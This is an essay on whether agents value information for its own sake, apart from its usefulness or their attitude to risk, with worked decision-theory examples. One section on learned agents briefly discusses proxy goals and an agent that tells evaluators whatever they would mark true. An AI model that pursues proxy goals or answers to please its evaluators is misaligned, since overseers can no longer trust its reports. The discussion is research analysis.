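# Wanting Information for Its Own Sake: Telling It Apart from Risk Attitude and Usefulness in Learned Agents

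## Three reasons an agent might look: usefulness, risk and wanting to know

Information seeking means spending time, money or effort on an observation. A surgeon orders a biopsy before deciding whether to operate, an investor buys a forecast, and a software agent opens a file before it answers a question. Decision theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies choice under uncertainty, has mostly explained this behavior as useful because the observation improves a later choice. But people also seek information when they have no choice left to improve. Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, contrast restaurant reviews and online maps, which guide what a person does next, with the news people want about future events that nobody can alter.

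Someone who wants news of that sort may dislike leaving a risk unresolved, or may just want to know. An observer would see the same behavior either way, in a person or a machine. In a machine, the motive matters in practice, because anyone who wants to limit what an agent looks up needs to know whether it will stop looking once doing so no longer serves the task.

### The ticket

An agent holds a ticket that pays 100 tomorrow with probability one half and otherwise pays nothing. The draw has already happened, but the agent does not know the result and can pay a fee to see it today. The *state* is whatever the agent is uncertain about, here whether the ticket is a winner. A *belief* assigns a probability to each possible state, and the agent starts with one half on winning and one half on losing.

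A *signal* is an observation whose result depends on the state and so can change the agent's belief. Seeing the draw moves the belief in a win from one half to either one or zero. A tip from a clerk who is right three times in four moves it to three quarters or one quarter. In both cases the possible later beliefs average out to the earlier one, as they do for any agent that reasons correctly. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) models information this way, as a spread of later beliefs centred on the earlier one.

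To compare the ticket with other options, decision theorists give each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good that outcome is for the agent. An option's *expected utility* is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. In the standard theory, an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. If utility rises in proportion to money, the ticket is exactly as good as a sure 50, its average payment, and the agent is risk-neutral. If utility is instead the square root of the payment, the ticket has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10), the same as a sure 25.

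A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. An agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent for the ticket is below 50, and risk-seeking if it is above 50. *Risk attitude* is therefore how an agent ranks a gamble against a sure amount equal to the gamble's average. This definition leaves out when the agent learns the result. A person could be indifferent between the ticket and a sure 50 and still hate waiting until tomorrow to find out, and much of the later dispute is about whether hating the wait counts as an attitude to risk.

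How looking can help the agent depends on what else the agent can do. If it can swap the ticket for a sure 50 until midnight, the draw is a *useful signal*, because the agent can keep a winning ticket and swap a losing one. Without the swap, the agent keeps the ticket whatever it sees, and looking today only tells it sooner what tomorrow's payment will be. The draw is then an *unusable signal*, which the literature calls non-instrumental information. Learning the outcome of a gamble before it pays, with the payment unchanged, is called *early resolution*. In the last version, the agent pays the fee to see a coin toss unrelated to the ticket. This *irrelevant signal* changes what the agent believes about the coin but leaves its belief about the ticket at one half.

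Psychologists have tested whether people want information they can't use. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) used a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal chance. While participants waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over, either from a set whose majority colour revealed the result or from a set that revealed nothing. The informative set cost up to 5 cents, deducted only from a win. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could instead accept pain in exchange for early news of a predetermined coin-flip lottery. Some people in each experiment chose to find out early on these terms. Bennett and colleagues called their finding an intrinsic valuation of information, but explained it with a model based on aversion to prolonged uncertainty. The same label can therefore cover both a wish to know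 and a dislike of unresolved risk.

### What a signal is worth to a later choice

The *instrumental value of information* is the gain in expected utility from being able to choose after seeing a signal instead of before. To find it, take the expected best payoff when the agent chooses after the signal, and subtract the best expected payoff when it chooses before. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives the formula in symbols, here for an agent with a finite list of actions:

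$$V(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\big]-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

Here σ is the signal, *s* the result the agent sees, θ the state, *a* an available action, and *u*(*a*, θ) the utility of taking that action in that state. The letter 𝔼 stands for an average weighted by the agent's beliefs. In the left-hand term, the agent picks the best action for each result and then averages over results. In the right-hand term, it averages over states and must choose one action for all of them.

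Suppose a risk-neutral agent can swap the ticket for a sure 50. Without the signal, keeping the ticket and swapping it both have an expected payoff of 50. With the signal, the agent keeps a winning ticket for 100 half the time and swaps a losing one for 50 the other half, for an average of 75. The agent would therefore pay up to 25, the difference between 75 and 50, to see the signal. Risk aversion can raise or lower that amount.

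The value of looking depends heavily on what the swap pays. If the swap pays 30, an agent that cannot look keeps the ticket and expects 50, while one that can look expects 65, so looking is worth 15. If the swap pays 70, looking raises the expected payoff from 70 to 85, so it is again worth 15. Looking is worth most when the agent would otherwise be indifferent between its options, and it is worth nothing when no result could change the agent's choice.

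For the same reason, a signal can change beliefs and have no instrumental value. Liang makes this point with repeated observations, and it also applies to the ticket. In the earlier example, the agent can swap the ticket for 50, and the clerk is right three times in four. If the clerk tips a winner, the agent keeps a ticket now worth 75 on average; if the clerk tips a loser, the agent swaps. This raises the expected payoff from 50 to 62.5, so the tip is worth 12.5. A second tip from an equally reliable and independent clerk doesn't raise the expected payoff further. When the clerks agree, the agent's confidence in their tip rises from three quarters to nine tenths, but it makes the same choice it would have made after one tip. When they disagree, its belief returns to one half, where keeping and swapping are equally good.

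The unusable signal has an instrumental value of zero for a simpler reason. The agent can only hold the ticket, so both terms of the formula equal 50. The irrelevant signal also has a value of zero, with or without a swap, because the coin doesn't change the agent's best action. An agent may still care whether it sees these signals, but any fee it pays buys something other than a better choice. An agent has an *intrinsic information preference* if it prefers to receive, or not to receive, a signal on which no choice can depend. The definition includes preferences against receiving a signal because some people would pay not to hear the result. It also leaves open the source of the preference, which could be discomfort with an unsettled gamble or a wish to know.

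### Agents whose preferences nobody wrote down

All of this assumes that the agent's utilities are known. When a programmer hand-codes an agent and specifies what counts as a good outcome, anyone with the code can work out what a signal should be worth to the agent. A *learned agent* is a system that learned how to choose through training, and its code doesn't specify what counts as a good outcome.

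In reinforcement learning, a common way of making learned agents, a program acts in some environment and receives a number, the *reward*, after each step. *Training* adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over time. The result is a *policy*, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines as a probability for each action given the situation. In the maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), for example, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a target object in a small maze and −0.1 for any other move, and each stage of training ran for three million steps. Today's large language models go through several stages of training, some of which use reinforcement learning.

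Designers can choose an agent's reward without controlling what it will want. The reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, and quite different preferences can produce the same behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else. The coin was usually at the end of the level, but when it was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and still went to the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a goal like "go to the end" a *proxy goal*, meaning one that produces much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones.

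"See the result" could be a proxy goal of this kind. Suppose that designers train an agent on many tickets, that a look always costs 5, and that 99 tickets in 100 can be swapped for 50. An agent that looks only when it can swap averages 69.80 per ticket, and one that looks every time averages 69.75. Their average scores in training differ by only 0.05, and they would not differ at all if every ticket could be swapped. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the situations that separate two goals are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy goal can score within a small margin of the best possible. Their theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

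A related limit holds for honesty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback is always correct. This is because an agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would mark as true does equally well. Curiosity presents a similar obstacle, since two agents with different aims can score the same.

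Brown and Young have some evidence that a trained policy can have something that deserves to be called a preference. They put 108 trained agents into mazes with pairs of objects that training had never set against each other, and counted which object each agent reached first. One score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, although nothing in the training objective had determined those choices. Preferences for features of the first target also persisted after a second stage of training had rewarded a different one. Coloured shapes are very different from information, but if a habit of looking persists as a preference for crosses does, an agent could pick it up in an early stage where looking was rewarded and carry it into work where looking has no use.

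Evolution may have given animals their curiosity by a similar route. Singh, Lewis and colleagues ask in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* which built-in rewards would lead to evolutionary success across a range of environments. From the same starting point, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that intrinsic and extrinsic reward signals lie along a continuum, with no hard and fast features separating them. For the ticket, this means separating why an agent came to like looking from what it likes now. Past usefulness may fully explain why the agent came to like looking, even if it now likes looking whether or not it is useful.

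### Four positions

Theorists take four main positions on why an agent gives something up to look. The first is that information is worth only what it helps an agent do. *Informational Substitutes* (2017), for example, sets curiosity aside and derives the value of a signal from the decision it serves. The second treats an attitude to information as a form of attitude to risk. It goes back to a 1978 model by David Kreps and Evan Porteus, which, as *Generalized stochastic differential utility and preference for information* recounts, widened expected utility to let an agent like or dislike information in itself. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) links that liking to classical measures of risk attitude. The third is that information can be a goal in its own right, which an agent pursues as it pursues payment and which a designer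 can build in. The fourth and most sceptical position is that preferences lack *identifiability*, meaning that the available observations of behaviour are not enough to determine which preferences produced it.

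## The view that information is worth only what it helps an agent do

The case for valuing information only for its usefulness starts from a proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in a three-page note in 1967. Good showed that an agent choosing between several acts never lowers its expected utility by first making a free observation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the note to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A bettor can estimate a horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and much other evidence. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer to bet on the better-informed one. Good answered, without assuming that bettors like knowing things, that the better-informed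 bettor can expect to do at least as well.

### Good's argument

The proof compares two ways of doing the same sum. Write *H*ᵢ for the possible states, *E*ₖ for the possible results of the observation, and *u*ᵢⱼ for the utility of act *j* in state *i*. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \Big[\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}\Big]\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k \Big[\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}\Big]$$

The bracket, which is the same on both sides, is the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from cases where the result is *k*. On the left side the agent chooses after seeing the result, and on the right side it chooses before seeing it, as in the formula for the instrumental value of information.

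For a risk-neutral agent that can swap the ticket for 50, the brackets are these:

| | Draw shows a win | Draw shows a loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Swap it for 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Best act for each result | 50 | 25 | 75 |

An agent that has seen the draw can always act as if it hadn't, so the bottom row's total is never lower than any total above it. It equals one of those totals only when the same act is best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

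Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version of Good's result in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published. The logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out several of the proof's conditions. Gathering the information must change nothing except the agent's beliefs. Skyrms's counterexample is a comedy film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will draw the right conclusion from the result and then act on it. A compulsive loser who always picks the worst option given the evidence does better without evidence.

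The theorem also fails for some theories of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. *Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news, so the agent takes only the opaque box. Now suppose the experimenter offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box before it chooses. An evidential agent declines, because it knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that people who take both usually find the opaque one empty.

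Acquiring information can also reduce welfare because of how others respond, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in a 1971 result cited in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025). A negotiator might sensibly refuse to read a free report if the other side would harden its terms after learning that she had read it. Refusing free information is therefore weak evidence that an agent dislikes knowing.

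### When one signal beats another for everyone

Good compared looking with not looking, while the mathematician David Blackwell asked when one signal is better than another for every agent, whatever its goals and decisions. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) takes its definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Signal A is more informative than signal B if, in every decision problem, an agent with A can achieve any pattern of expected losses across the states that an agent with B can.

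No one can check every possible decision problem, so Blackwell related this definition to a simpler one. B is a *garbling* of A, meaning A with noise added, if someone who sees only the result of A can reproduce B using a randomising device. For example, the clerk's report is a garbling of the draw. Anyone who has seen the draw can imitate a clerk who is right three times in four by rolling a four-sided die and reporting the draw truthfully on three faces and falsely on the fourth.

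Blackwell proved that if B is a garbling of A, then A is more informative. He proved the converse only for problems with two states, such as winning and losing, and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with proving the equivalence for signals with finitely many results, gave a new proof, and removed that restriction.

The theorem leaves many pairs of signals unranked, because which signal is better depends on the decision. Suppose a newspaper names half of the winning tickets and never names a losing one. If it names the agent's ticket, the agent is certain of a win; if it doesn't, the agent's belief in a win falls to one third. When the sure alternative is 30, the clerk's tip is worth 2.50 to a risk-neutral agent and the newspaper is worth nothing, because the agent keeps the ticket whatever it reads. When the sure alternative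 is 80, the clerk's tip is worth nothing and the newspaper is worth 5.

A testable consequence of Blackwell's ranking is that an agent that seeks information only to make better decisions should never pay more for the clerk's tip than for the draw. We learn much less about motive from a preference for the draw, because an agent that simply wanted its beliefs to move as far as possible would also choose it.

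### Why an unusable signal is worth nothing

Under expected utility, even a strongly risk-averse agent would not give up reward to get news early just because the news ends its uncertainty. The reason is clearest from the agent's *value function*, which gives the best expected utility the agent can reach at each possible belief. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) uses this function to compare how much agents gain from information.

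If the value function is a straight line, the gains from results that raise the agent's belief cancel the losses from results that lower it, and the signal is worth nothing. If the function bends upwards between the later beliefs, the signal is worth something. Let *p* be the probability that the ticket wins. A risk-neutral agent that can swap the ticket for 50 has the value function max(100*p*, 50), which is flat up to one half and then rises. The kink at one half gives the draw its value. Without the swap, the function is 100*p*, or 10*p* with square-root utility, and both are straight lines. Risk aversion bends the relation between money and utility. A signal has value only if the relation between belief and expected utility bends, and that requires a choice between acts.

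The experiment by Bennett and colleagues is a good test case because the fee was deducted only from winnings. A participant who agreed to pay 5 cents exchanged an even chance of 20 cents for an even chance of 15. Anyone who prefers more money to less should refuse, whatever their attitude to risk. Some participants paid, so at least one of the assumptions behind this conclusion was false for them.

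One assumption is *independence*. If an agent prefers a sure 50 to the ticket, it must also prefer a coin toss that yields 50 on heads to one that yields the ticket on heads, when both yield nothing on tails. Independence makes expected utility an average weighted by probabilities, which keeps the value function straight when the agent has only one act. It also ensures that the act an agent planned for a losing draw still seems best after it sees one, and Good's argument relies on this.

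*Reduction of compound lotteries* is the assumption that an agent cares only about the overall probability of each final payment, however many stages of chance lead to it. Seeing the draw today splits the ticket into two stages but leaves the overall chance of 100 at one half. An agent that satisfies this assumption therefore pays nothing to see a draw it cannot use, even if it violates independence. So economists who want to model a taste for early or late resolution have to drop the reduction assumption.

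The remaining assumption is that outcomes do not include beliefs. The agent's utility depends on what the ticket pays, not on how the agent feels overnight. A defender of the usefulness view could count a night without suspense as part of the outcome, which would let an expected-utility agent pay for early news. But the view would then rule out very little, since any look could count as useful for producing the state of mind that follows it.

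### Risk attitude and the price of a useful signal

Once the agent can act on the draw, its risk attitude does affect what it will pay. Take an agent with square-root utility and a sure alternative of 50, and let *f* be a fee that it pays whatever the draw shows. Without looking, it swaps the ticket, because the utility of 50 is about 7.07 and the expected utility of the ticket is 5. If it looks, it ends with 100 − *f* half the time and 50 − *f* the other half. The highest fee it will accept makes looking exactly as good as swapping blind:

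$$\tfrac12\sqrt{100-f}+\tfrac12\sqrt{50-f}=\sqrt{50}$$

The solution is *f* = 21.875, compared with 25 for a risk-neutral agent. It is lower because looking replaces a sure 50 with a gamble between about 78 and 28, and a risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its expected payoff.

With a sure alternative of 30, the agent again swaps if it cannot look, since the utility of 30 is about 5.48. The equation becomes

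$$\tfrac12\sqrt{100-f}+\tfrac12\sqrt{30-f}=\sqrt{30}$$

and the highest fee is about 24.8. A risk-neutral agent would pay only 15. It keeps the ticket when it cannot look, so the draw helps it only by rescuing 30 from a losing ticket. The risk-averse agent would have given up every winning ticket for 30, and the draw lets it keep them. The same calculation for two more alternatives gives:

| Sure alternative | Highest fee, risk-neutral | Highest fee, square-root utility |
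|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 19 |
| 30 | 15 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 21.9 |
| 70 | 15 | 14.2 |

*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* (2013) proves a general result that covers the table's top and bottom rows. If two agents would both turn down a gamble without information, the more risk-averse one values the information less. If both would accept it, the more risk-averse one values perfect information more, though this need not hold for partial information. Without looking, both agents would swap the ticket for a sure 70, and both would keep it if offered a sure 20. If offered a sure 30, they would choose differently, so the result does not apply.

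Making an agent still more risk-averse can also reverse the effect. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues give an explanation from medicine. A very risk-averse patient may want treatment even after a negative diagnostic test, in which case the test cannot change the decision. In the ticket example, the most extreme agent judges every option by its worst payment. It would pay nothing to learn the draw at any of the four alternatives, because a losing ticket would leave it with the sure amount minus the fee. Whitmeyer likewise finds that greater risk aversion has no fixed effect on the value of information.

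The value of information also depends on which acts are available, and adding an act can lower it. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor treating a hand that is equally likely to be sprained or fractured can put it in a cast or do nothing. Any information about the injury helps. If an insurer also covers gentle exercises, which help a fracture a little and a sprain not at all, the exercises become the best choice for an undecided doctor. A scan that shifts her belief only slightly is then worthless. Covering surgery would not have this effect, because surgery is worth doing only when she is confident of a displaced fracture.

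These results show that an observer can mistake risk aversion for curiosity when a signal is useful. Suppose an agent with a sure alternative of 30 pays 24 to see the draw. An observer who assumed the agent was risk-neutral would attribute 15 of that to the-draw's usefulness and the other 9 to curiosity. But an agent with square-root utility and no curiosity would also pay 24. The unusable draw avoids this particular mistake, because the same agent would pay nothing to see it.

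### Calculating the value of a look

The argument so far concerns how much an agent should give up for information, given its preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a further claim about which agents will exist in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI would most likely estimate the value of information and not need a drive to find things out.

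Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an intelligent system could learn what it needs to know without being curious. People who expect any such system to be curious assume that it would otherwise never learn these things, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a false dilemma. Any agent that has to predict and steer the world must investigate unfamiliar things, but delight in discovery is only the way that humans get this done. An agent could do it by calculation, and would then waste no time on useless puzzles. They compare a pill that made such an agent feel curious to a drug that made a person feel delighted whenever they opened a car door. People open car doors in order to run errands such as shopping, and the drug wouldn't help with those.

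Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some AIs may not work this way. They say large language models may end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their *terminal values*, the things they pursue for their own sake, as humans did. In a note, they add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth investigating, though they doubt these would closely resemble human curiosity.

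Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation if it had the chance. This part of their argument is weaker, because an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would lose something it valued by making the change. They use the same reasoning elsewhere in the piece, where an AI that wants only titanium cubes refuses to become one that wants happiness because there would be fewer cubes. In another note, they accept the exception and limit the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't already prefer the emotional way of investigating. Their case is therefore much stronger for agents that never valued discovery for its own sake than for agents that came to value it in training.

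A participant in an online debate about AI and curiosity similarly compared a curiosity drive to an innate drive not to lose the queen in chess. The participant argued that a chess program doesn't need such a drive, even though the queen is important and positions vary, because it can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad, or work out the consequences in each position. AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess extremely well, supports this argument. Another participant worried that an AI with its curiosity turned off might miss a fire hose while rescuing someone from a burning house. The first replied that a sufficiently capable AI would notice that it was missing things and correct for it, but also thought that a curiosity drive was probably essential early in reinforcement learning and that designers might be able to turn it off later.

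The comparison works well for chess partly because chess is unusually easy to learn from. Every game ends in a result, AlphaZero could play millions of games, and players win and lose queens in most of them. Most things worth finding out about the world come up less often.

### Discoveries that nobody could have listed

Good's formula needs a list of possible results, with a probability and a best act for each. A real agent with limited time and knowledge often cannot write that list, and the main objection to the usefulness view starts from this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider someone who notices an odd patch of dirt and has no reason to think it important. A curious person might dig anyway and find buried treasure, while an agent that had never thought of treasure would calculate that digging was pointless.

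They reply that usefulness should be calculated for a policy of looking rather than for a single look. An agent can learn from past cases that investigating some kinds of oddity has been useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and can then investigate similar oddities whenever that takes little effort. Suppose that digging loses the agent 1 point and that one odd patch in 200 hides something worth 500 points. The average return is 2.5 points, so the agent gains 1.5 points per patch on average without having to list what might be buried. If digging loses it 3 points instead, it should not dig.

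London and Mohseni give a formal argument related to this reply. They model a bounded agent that can pause to think about its options in more detail but does not know what distinctions it will discover. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing has strictly positive expected utility. Their theorem concerns discoveries about an agent's own values and options, so it doesn't directly cover buried treasure, but it does show that an agent can expect to gain from a discovery it cannot describe in advance. The agent still needs probabilities for how much its valuations might change, which is a demanding requirement for an agent that couldn't foresee the discovery.

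The agent also has to get this policy from somewhere. At the odds above, an agent that learned only from its own digging would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing in its first 200 patches, and might reasonably stop. A drive to dig would keep it going. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an agent that can generalise from history, including other people's finds, which is fair for a superintelligence. For a less capable agent, a built-in liking for novelty may be the better design, even if the designer cares only about the finds. We would need experiments to find out whether training on task reward alone produces a sensible policy of looking.

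Accepting the reply also weakens the prediction about unusable signals. An agent that investigates whatever is cheap may well pay a few cents to see a lottery result it can't use, because checking whether each signal could matter takes effort. On that occasion, it would behave just like an agent that wanted the information for its own sake. The two should differ when the same unusable signal comes up repeatedly or its price rises. An agent following an instrumental policy should learn that such signals never help it and stop buying them. If it keeps buying them after it has had every chance to learn this, usefulness no longer explains its behavior.

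## The view that attitude to information is a form of attitude to risk

An agent that keeps buying a signal after learning that it can never use it has a preference that expected utility over payments cannot describe. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) introduced the first model that could describe such a preference. The model drops the reduction assumption, so an agent may prefer one lottery to another only because the uncertainty resolves at a different time.

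Skiadas (1998), in *Recursive utility and preferences for information*, uses an example to show why the theory must account separately for when information arrives. Someone receives either $100 or nothing every day for ten years. In the daily lottery, a new coin toss decides each day's payment. In the one-toss lottery, a single toss decides whether the holder gets $100 every day or nothing at all. Most people would call the one-toss lottery riskier, but a utility function that just adds up across days and outcomes ranks the two equally. Now suppose someone tosses all the daily coins today and announces the results, while the payments still arrive day by day. This changes when the holder learns the results, but not the probability of any stream of payments. An agent can prefer either version of the daily lottery to the other only if its preferences cover information as well as money.

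### Averaging twice

Kreps and Porteus value a gamble in stages. For each result a signal could have, average the utility of the payments, using the belief the agent would hold after seeing that result. Apply a second function, φ, to that average. Then average over the results:

$$V=\sum_k q_k\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid k]\big)$$

Here *q*ₖ is the probability of result *k*, *x* is the payment and *u* is the agent's utility for it. If φ is a straight line, the two averages merge into one and the agent is an ordinary expected-utility agent that doesn't care about timing. If φ is *convex* (bends upwards), pushing the averages apart raises the total and the agent likes early resolution. If φ is *concave* (bends downwards), the agent dislikes early resolution. The geometry is the same as for the value function of an agent that can swap its ticket, but here the bend comes from the agent's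 tastes rather than from a choice between acts.

In the ticket example, suppose that utility equals money and φ squares its input. With late resolution, the only average is 50. Its square is 2,500, the same as for a sure 50, so the ticket is worth 50. With early resolution, the averages are 100 and 0, and the mean of their squares is 5,000. The ticket is then worth about 70.7, the sure amount whose square is 5,000. If φ instead takes the square root, early resolution gives a mean of 5, so the ticket is worth 25. The table adds the clerk's tip and the newspaper that names half of the winning tickets.

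| What the agent sees today | Value if φ squares | Value if φ takes the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| The clerk's tip | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| The newspaper | 57.7 | 46.7 |
| The draw | 70.7 | 25 |

An agent like the one in the middle column would pay the 5-cent fee in the lottery experiment by Bennett and colleagues, as some participants did, because it values an even chance of 15 cents at 10.6 cents if it learns the result early, and an even chance of 20 cents at 10 cents if it learns the result late.

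The model ties information to risk because, when the agent compares a gamble with a sure amount, it applies both *u* and φ if the gamble resolves today, but only *u* if the gamble resolves when it pays. The agent can therefore have different attitudes to early-resolving and late-resolving risk, and its information preference is the difference between these attitudes. When φ squares its input, the agent in the table is risk-neutral about late gambles and risk-seeking about early ones.

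But liking early news doesn't require a taste for gambling. Suppose the agent has square-root utility and a φ that squares. The two functions cancel for early gambles, so the ticket is worth 50 if the agent sees the draw today and 25 if it waits. This agent is risk-averse about late gambles and risk-neutral about early ones. It would accept a ticket with a prize of 50 instead of 100 in return for knowing today.

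So an observer who measures risk attitude with gambles that all resolve at the same time learns nothing about an agent's information preference. For example, three agents with linear utility, whose φ is straight, squaring and square-root respectively, all value the late ticket at exactly 50. Even extreme risk aversion doesn't imply a preference about timing. Skiadas generalises Kreps and Porteus's result to agents that evaluate risk by other rules, including judging a gamble by its worst case. A worst-case agent is indifferent to timing however sharply φ bends, because the worst payment is the same whenever the agent learns the outcome.

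Whether this reduces curiosity to risk attitude depends on what a reduction is required to show. The model restates a liking for early news as a claim about two kinds of gamble, but the translation also works in reverse, since an agent that simply enjoyed knowing whether it had won could produce every number in the middle column. The model does make one prediction that does not follow from a general wish to know. Because φ depends only on the average utility of the agent's own payments, a Kreps-Porteus agent pays nothing to see a coin toss unrelated to its ticket.

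An observed φ may also be curved because early information is useful. Kreps and Porteus suggested that a taste for early resolution may reflect a planning problem that the model leaves out. If the agent can swap its ticket for 50 and the observer doesn't know this, the observer will see the agent pay for an early draw and infer a convex φ with a kink at 50. Skiadas illustrates a concave φ with a person who delays seeing a doctor for fear of bad news. Early news would help that person plan, and this benefit can outweigh the fear, so someone with a concave φ may still go.

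### Two parameters for three attitudes

Most applied work uses a version of the model that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published in 1989. It values a stream of consumption by working backwards from the future. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, write it as

$$U_t^{\rho}=(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\rho}+\beta\,\big[\mathbb{E}_t\,(U_{t+1}^{\alpha})\big]^{\rho/\alpha}$$

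where *c* is consumption in the current period, *U* is the value of everything from a given period on, and β is the weight on the future. The parameter α governs *relative risk aversion*, which equals 1 − α and measures how strongly the agent avoids gambles over a share of its wealth. The parameter ρ governs the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how readily the agent shifts consumption from one period to another. When α equals ρ, the exponents cancel and the formula becomes ordinary discounted expected utility. Otherwise the agent prefers early resolution exactly when

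$$\text{relative risk aversion}\;>\;\frac{1}{\text{elasticity of intertemporal substitution}}$$

An example shows where the condition comes from. An agent will consume 50 today for certain, and either 100 or 25 tomorrow, depending on a coin toss. It weights the two days equally, its elasticity is one, and its relative risk aversion is two. With late resolution, it first reduces tomorrow's gamble to a sure 40 and then combines that with today's 50, for an overall value of 44.7. With early resolution, it first combines the two days, which gives 70.7 after heads and 35.4 after tails, and then reduces that gamble to 47.1. Early resolution is better because combining the gamble with today's fixed 50 narrows it before the agent adjusts for risk.

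A risk-neutral agent with the same elasticity gets 55.9 from late resolution and 53.0 from early, so it prefers late resolution. An agent with a relative risk aversion of one gets exactly 50 from either.

An economist who sets α from evidence about gambles and ρ from evidence about saving has no parameter left for the agent's attitude to when risk resolves, so the formula determines it. Part of the link between information preference and risk attitude is therefore a by-product of a convenient formula, which makes the claim that one is a form of the other look stronger than it is. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, state the general problem, which is that no existing model of choice over time separates risk preferences from time preferences while also keeping the agent's plans consistent and leaving it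 indifferent to when risk resolves. They find conditions under which one older model does all of this for the problem of saving and investing.

### The price of knowing next month

Epstein and colleagues asked how strong the automatic third attitude is. Financial economists use Epstein-Zin preferences to explain, among other things, why shares have returned so much more than safe assets. They check that the implied risk aversion is believable, but they had not checked the implied demand for early news. Epstein and colleagues proposed a thought experiment to check it. Your lifetime consumption is uncertain, and you will learn it only as it happens. What fraction of your consumption, now and in every later period, would you give up to learn next month what all of it will be? The uncertainty is about consumption, not income, so you can't use the news to save or plan.

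They calculated the answer for agents in several published models. They also calculated what each agent would give up to remove the risk altogether.

| Model of consumption | Relative risk aversion | Elasticity | Price of learning everything next month | Price of removing all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, lasting shifts in growth (Bansal and Yaron) | 10 | 1.5 | 29% | 56% |
| Rare disasters (Barro) | 4 | 2 | 18% | 29% |
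| Rare disasters whose likelihood drifts over time (Wachter) | 3 | 1 | 42% | 65% |

The price depends heavily on how long shocks last. When each month's growth is independent of the previous month's, an agent with the preferences in the top row pays only 9.5 per cent. With low enough risk aversion and elasticity, the price is slightly negative, meaning the agent would pay to delay the news.

Epstein and colleagues found the large figures implausible. They asked why you would give up a quarter of your consumption "just to know earlier, when I can't even use that information?" They concede that this is introspection and that other people's may differ. They also knew of no market or experimental data on the strength of the preference, since the experiments then available mostly tested only whether people preferred early or late resolution. The figures are still a problem for anyone who wants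 to derive information preferences from risk aversion. Bringing the elasticity close to the inverse of risk aversion would make them small, but the models would then fit other market data worse.

Epstein and colleagues argue that users of the formula can't justify a high price for early information by appealing to the anxiety of waiting. An anxious agent would want more compensation for a gamble the longer it had to wait to learn the outcome, so its willingness to accept the same gamble could change simply because the date came closer. Recursive utility, the family of models that includes the formula, rules out such changes. The aversion to prolonged uncertainty that Bennett and colleagues used to explain their results therefore differs from the preference for early resolution in the Epstein-Zin formula, although both predict that people will pay for news they can't use.

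### Agents that like every signal

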